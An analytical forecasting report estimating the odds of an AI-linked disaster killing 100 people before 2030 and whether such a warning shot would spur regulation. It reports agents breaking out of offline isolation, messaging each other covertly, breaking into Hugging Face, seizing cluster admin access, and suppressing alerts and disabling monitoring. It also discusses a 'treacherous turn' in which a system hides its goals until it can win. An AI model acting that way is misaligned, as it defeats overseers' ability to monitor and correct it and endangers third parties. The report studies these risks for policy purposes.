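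A reasonable estimate is a 1% to 3% chance that an AI-assisted biological attack kills at least 100 people before 2030. The estimate is closer to 1% if we give more weight to the trial and the historical record, and closer to 3% if we assume that newer models have removed many of the obstacles.

### Cyberattack

Cyberattacks kill people indirectly, by cutting off services they depend on, such as hospital care, power or clean water. The best evidence on deaths concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay compared attacks on US hospitals with claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38% among patients already admitted when an attack began, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients*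 (2026).

SecureWorld (2024) gives an earlier estimate that 74 attacks caused 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, which is less than one death per attack. At this rate, 100 deaths would take 110 to 176 attacks, or somewhat fewer if younger patients are included. To kill 100 people, a single event would have to disable many hospitals at once, perhaps through software they all use. It might also kill more people per hospital, because patients could no longer go to an unaffected hospital nearby.

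Deaths from cyberattacks on hospitals are hard to count, since researchers infer them from death rates and usually can't tell which patients would otherwise have lived. Hospitals occasionally identify one. In 2025, King's College Hospital in London confirmed that a long wait for a blood test during a ransomware attack the year before had contributed to a patient's death. If an attack killed 100 people this way, establishing the toll might take years, and someone would still have to show that the attackers had relied on AI.

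A long power cut could kill 100 people. When a winter storm hit Texas in February 2021, more than 4 million homes and businesses lost electricity, many of them for days. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two-thirds of them from the cold. An attacker would need to cause a similar failure in similarly dangerous weather. The 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid cut power to roughly 230,000 customers for up to six hours, with no known deaths.

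No publicly known cyberattack has killed 100 people, with or without AI. The Metaculus question about an AI cyberattack on infrastructure resolved no, but it covered only the period through 2024, and AI has become far better at hacking since then.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Nobody had planted a way in, and no human helped. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

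AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team fought back, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Unlike breaking into a company's network, cutting off a city's power requires control of physical equipment and enough damage to prevent a quick repair. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless says organisations must reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

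Safeguards on commercial models may offer only temporary protection. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months on AISI's cyber tests in 2025, and by less in early 2026. AISI cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the latest gains. Even if the gap grew to 18 months, they would match today's best models by mid-2028. Defenders will also have better tools by then, but hospitals and utilities often run old equipment that they can't easily replace or take offline.

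Criminals generally want money, and killing hospital patients brings police attention without increasing the ransom. States can do more damage but have to fear retaliation. These motives help explain why hackers have killed so few people, and AI doesn't obviously change them, but it does let more people attempt a large attack, including reckless ones. A 3% to 6% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack killing at least 100 people by the end of 2029 seems reasonable. The chance that such an attack both happens and is confirmed in time is somewhat lower.

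### Autonomous agents

An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. To kill 100 people, a malfunctioning agent would need access to equipment or services that people's lives depend on, and would have to keep running until the damage was done.

AI agents already behave in unintended ways often enough to cause problems. AISI published an incident report about an agent that took unsanctioned actions during one of its routine cyber tests. AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

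None of these incidents killed anyone, mainly because the agents were running on computers whose failure doesn't endanger lives. Harming people also wouldn't have helped the agents do their assigned tasks. The incidents are therefore good evidence that operators can lose control of agents, but they help little in estimating how many people would die as a result.

The risk will grow if companies give agents more access to hospitals, factories and power networks. Even an agent that isn't hostile might shut down a monitoring system that was slowing its work, without taking account of the patients who relied on it. But operators of dangerous equipment usually have manual controls and independent safety systems, and most have little reason to remove them within three years. The chance that a malfunctioning agent kills at least 100 people before 2030 is therefore perhaps 1%.

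### Vehicles, aircraft, medicine and infrastructure

Ordinary accidents may be more likely. Self-driving cars are the most visible physical use of AI, but they could kill 100 people at once only if something like a faulty update made cars across a fleet crash within hours.

In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down because of faulty sensor readings. That software followed fixed rules, so most people wouldn't call it AI, but the crashes show that an automated system on a single airliner can kill more than 100 people in minutes. Aviation regulators have been slow to approve machine learning for critical flight controls, so before 2030 AI seems more likely to contribute to a crash through maintenance or air traffic control. Investigators might then put most of the blame on the people who approved its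 advice.

Medical AI affects far more patients, but mostly one at a time. In 2021, researchers tested a widely used tool from the US health-records company Epic that was meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that it missed two-thirds of cases. A tool like this could contribute to 100 deaths across many hospitals without anyone connecting them. A bad update to drug pumps or other connected devices would be easier to recognise as one event, although staff would probably stop using the devices after the first deaths.

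Infrastructure failures have come closer to killing 100 people. In August 2003, a software bug disabled the alarms at an Ohio power company, so its operators did not realise that their lines were failing. The blackout spread to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. Ordinary software has already contributed to a disaster of roughly this size, which makes it easier to understand why LEAP's forecasters ranked infrastructure errors among the most likely causes.

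Utilities are unlikely to hand control of the grid to a language model soon, but they could use AI to write code, forecast demand or advise operators. A mistake in any of these uses could have similar effects. A 2% to 4% chance seems reasonable for all these accidents together, if AI has to be a main cause. The chance would be higher if any contribution from AI counted, because AI-written code will soon be in almost every system.

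### The case that slow deployment limits the danger

Some researchers would consider most of these estimates too high. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between what a model can do, the products that companies build with it, and how widely people use those products. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill, because organisations have to test the technology, regulators have to approve it and failures are expensive. They cite the sepsis tool as one example of a system that disappointed in practice.

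On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful, since the same persuasive email could be marketing or fraud. They therefore want the main defences to be outside the model, where there is more information about what someone is doing. For example, email providers can filter out fraudulent messages, and software companies can use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

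The laboratory trial supports them, because models that beat virologists on a written test barely helped novices with lab work. The biosecurity survey also supports them, because experts thought that DNA screening and stronger model safeguards would together remove most of the added risk. But governments and companies have to put these defences in place, and they may not do so by 2029.

Slow adoption also protects much better against accidents than against attacks. An airline can wait ten years to adopt a new system, but an attacker can use one on the day it appears. Slow adoption can even help the attacker, if a hospital takes months to install a software fix that AI found in an afternoon. Defences against disease take even longer to put in place, because governments can't update people's immune systems the way companies update software.

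Critics also doubt that adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals often start using chatbots without waiting for their institutions' approval. The US military's use of Claude in targeting is a more serious example, because war is a setting where caution should have slowed adoption.

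In a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* in late 2025, the two sides agreed that AI would no longer be a normal technology if much more general systems were developed and widely deployed within the decade. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon that will happen. Through 2029, Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case for low estimates of accidents in regulated industries such as aviation. Their case is weaker for cyberattacks, where AI's abilities are improving fastest and an attacker needs nobody's approval.

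## Judging whether a smaller disaster would come first, and what it would change

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of a global catastrophe, that could prompt a protective response. People who expect one often treat two claims as one: that a limited AI disaster will come before any global catastrophe, and that it would lead people to act. Either could be true without the other. Governments might do nothing useful after several hundred deaths, or might act before anyone dies.

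### Whether small disasters come first

With most hazards, small disasters far outnumber large ones. The sizes of epidemics and wars roughly follow a power law, so each hundredfold increase in the death toll reduces the number of events by a roughly constant factor. The creator of Manifold's "AI disaster" markets thinks we should expect a similar pattern for AI, and set up the series to trace it. They consider thought experiments in which the toll jumps from a few deaths to eight billion too weak to override that pattern.

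In April 2025, the markets put the odds of an AI disaster before 2040 at 78% for at least 100 deaths and 36% for at least 10,000. If disasters strike at random, those odds correspond to an average of −ln(1 − 0.78), or about 1.5 events, and −ln(1 − 0.36), or about 0.45, so the number of events falls by a factor of 3.4 for each hundredfold rise in deaths. If that pattern continues to 800 million deaths, only about one in 70 disasters that kill at least 100 people would be a global catastrophe, so the first would almost certainly be smaller. These numbers are imprecise because the markets had only a handful of traders, but wars and terrorist attacks become rarer more quickly as deaths rise, and the same pattern in AI disasters would strengthen the conclusion.

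This calculation assumes that small and large disasters have the same kinds of cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for halting the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), disagree. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to shut it down. In a comment on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, Yudkowsky said that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. Another user asked what could make the toll jump suddenly from nobody to everybody.

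A smaller disaster might not come first if an AI waits to seize control until it is likely to succeed. Suppose a system is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend, and that they would retrain it or shut it down after a failed attempt. It would then do better by behaving well until its chance of success was high enough. The harm could go from almost none to total even if the system's abilities had improved smoothly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014).

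The argument requires a system that is patient and judges its own chances well. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives reasons to doubt both. Companies replace their models often, so a model that expects its successor to have different goals may lose its chance to act on its own goals by waiting. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system that is excellent at hacking may badly overestimate its ability to survive afterwards. If progress is slow, the period in which systems can do damage but can't win will be longer.

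Failed attempts to escape or seize resources, each more competent than the last, would support the gradual view, while models that behave well only when they think someone is watching would support the sudden one. A clean record is weak evidence either way, because it could come from a safe system or from a dangerous one waiting for an opportunity. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Such behaviour could hide a dangerous system, but OpenAI found it, so it is also an early warning.

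Misuse and accidents are different because neither depends on an AI waiting to act. Many people of varying skill may try to misuse AI, and the less skilled will probably cause limited damage before someone causes a great deal. A biological attack that killed 200 people would therefore be good evidence that a larger one was possible, but almost no evidence about whether an AI was deceiving its developers.

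Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker AI might cause a disaster, but they doubt people would learn the right lesson. After an AI-assisted pandemic, for example, companies might argue they had to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one. Malfunctioning agents account for only about a tenth of the risk estimated above for causes outside war, so people would probably learn little about misalignment from the first such disaster to kill 100 people.

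### When disasters change the law

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Thomas Birkland, who developed the idea in the 1990s, argued that such events can push an issue up the political agenda and give groups that want change a chance to press for it, but they don't determine what happens next.

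In the autumn of 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 people in the United States, roughly this question's threshold. Its maker had mixed the drug with a poisonous solvent. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933, and in June 1938 it passed one that required companies to show a drug was safe before selling it.

Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, harmed far more people, causing severe birth defects in some 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it without better safety data. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but his bill was in trouble when the Washington Post told Kelsey's story on 15 July 1962. Congress then passed a strengthened version, which President Kennedy signed on 10 October. Its best-known provision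 required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The disaster thus helped to pass a remedy written for a different problem, since thalidomide was unsafe and the 1938 law had already kept it off the US market.

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody is known to have died, but well over 100,000 people left the area. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended new operating licences, and in 1980 it issued a long list of requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. Utilities then ordered no new reactors for decades, but they had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s, so the accident explains only part of the industry's decline.

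In all three cases, people could see what had gone wrong and which company was responsible. Visible victims helped to pass the drug laws, but Three Mile Island shows that a frightening near miss can be enough when a regulator already has the power to act. Both drug laws drew on a remedy drafted in advance, which allowed Congress to move within months and largely determined the content of the new rules.

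These cases are famous because something changed afterward. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and a laboratory leak remains a possible origin, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that by August 2025 governments still hadn't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous.

Smaller incidents have already influenced AI policy. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) gives the example of the pushback against discriminatory algorithms in the UK's visa system. Preparation for larger emergencies is incomplete. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) finds that no existing resource systematically matches a wide range of AI scenarios to the abilities a government would need to respond.

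AI also poses a problem that thalidomide did not, because it may be part of the defence against the harm it causes. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* therefore treats hostility to further AI development as a separate condition for an effective warning. It expects a pandemic to produce little such hostility, since AI would help develop treatments and investigators might never establish that AI had helped make the pathogen. AI's role in a cyberattack would be easier to detect, but the likely response would be to buy more AI for defence.

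### The Hugging Face break-in

The closest thing to a focusing event for AI in 2026 was a security incident that hurt nobody. In July, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents, which were supposed to work separately and offline, found ways to leave each other messages on a shared server and to reach the internet through it. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, so they looked for the answers elsewhere. From 10 July, they used leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face. They gained nothing by it. Most already had an answer that would have passed, but wrongly assumed that the test would check how they had found it.

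The agents left written evidence and got in each other's way, and some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. This supports the view that misaligned systems will fail visibly before they can cause the worst harm, at least for systems of this ability.

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and later called the incident a "warning shot". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the two-week pause covered only some training, and that the largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also began requiring automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.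 In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

The break-in doesn't account for all of this. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards partly because of the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access in a separate incident.

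Politicians also responded quickly. By 23 July, House members had proposed a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A second bill, on security standards for AI agents, followed in September (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Neither appears to have become law. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

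California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had misled the public and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. Boone quotes OpenAI as replying that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The case relies on existing rules about unfair business practices and public nuisances, so the attorney general didn't need a new AI law. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harms they attribute to ChatGPT, so the company's legal trouble doesn't come only from the break-in.

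### The political response to Minab

The Minab strike killed more than 150 people, but the political response has mostly concerned access to information. In June, senators added a provision to the annual defence bill that would restrict Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon released information about the strike. Stassis (2026) reports in *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* that the provision also covered US attacks on boats, so Minab was not its only cause. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

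On 13 July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the Iran school strike within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings are still unpublished. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn were still setting out what lawmakers should ask about AI targeting and the protection of civilians (2026, *Questions for Congress*). The Pentagon does not appear to have changed its rules on military AI because of the strike.

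The number of deaths doesn't explain the difference between the two responses. OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried out the break-in and published a detailed account, whereas AI's part in the strike is disputed and the Pentagon is investigating itself. The people killed at Minab were foreigners in a country at war with the United States, and no state attorney general could sue on their behalf. AI had also become much better at hacking between February and July, which probably made Congress and OpenAI more ready to act. With only two events, we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

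### Forecasts and public opinion

LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an AI system's first release to the public because of safety concerns. The experts' median was 25% for 2028 and 75% for 2034. The survey closed before the break-in, so a new one might produce higher numbers.

A government may act without a disaster. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because the models were already public. Some panellists expected warning events to bring protective rules before a global catastrophe. Those who expected restrictions to come late thought companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action.

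In Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), 22 forecasters gave a 69% chance that, if such a disaster happened, the policy response would be insufficient. The figure is a snapshot from a question opened in August 2024. It's also a poor guide to what would follow 100 deaths, because it assumes a toll ten thousand times as high and "insufficient" is a matter of judgement.

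The public supported regulation before the break-in. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters, found that a majority preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no rules. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, 36% of US voters called AI "a big threat" and another 35% called it "concerning".

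The best available evidence on how the break-in affects opinion comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August, in which participants reacted to arguments for AI regulation. The first script cited warnings from AI executives, which conservatives found unconvincing. The second replaced them with the story of the break-in, which had a "sizable persuasive effect" on whether people found catastrophic risks plausible. But the firm also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to the two versions at random. A survey experiment in which a randomly chosen half of participants heard the story would separate its effect from that of the other changes.

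Most participants had not heard of the break-in before the session, although it had been public for weeks. In the first round, people had also supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. A warning shot may therefore matter more for making politicians treat the issue as urgent than for creating support.

Public alarm might not slow the companies down either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models AI development as a race in which a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally. If the disaster has probability p whoever leads, and each company would lose D, both expect to lose p × D. A smaller disaster that raises their estimate of D makes leading and following worse by the same amount, so neither company has a new reason to let the other lead. If each also believes that its own system is safer than its rival's,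 a higher D gives both more reason to win and speeds up the race. Liability could change this by making the company that caused the disaster pay more than the others.

### How a response could make things worse

A disaster can build political support for plans that have little to do with its cause. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the US invasion of Iraq, which some officials had wanted before the attacks of September 11, 2001. They think a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, if enough politicians already wanted one. Someone who thinks the main danger is misuse would consider such a ban misdirected.

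People may also blame the wrong cause. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines a misaligned AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and much of the public has lost interest by the time investigators find the real cause. The opposite mistake is possible too. If the public blamed AI for Minab, the Pentagon might replace its software without correcting its old target records or rehiring the specialists who protect civilians.

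A lawsuit based on a company's own incident reports may lead other companies to write fewer of them, unless the law requires them to report. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. If that is true, the public record already understates the problem.

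Repeated minor incidents can also make people less alert. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board and unauthorised internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the company did not act on the wider danger. Outside experts may also adjust their standards. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* quotes a researcher who would have become more worried only after seeing an AI take control of a data centre. On 19 July, agents came close to that when they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and some of the company's paused training resumed within weeks.
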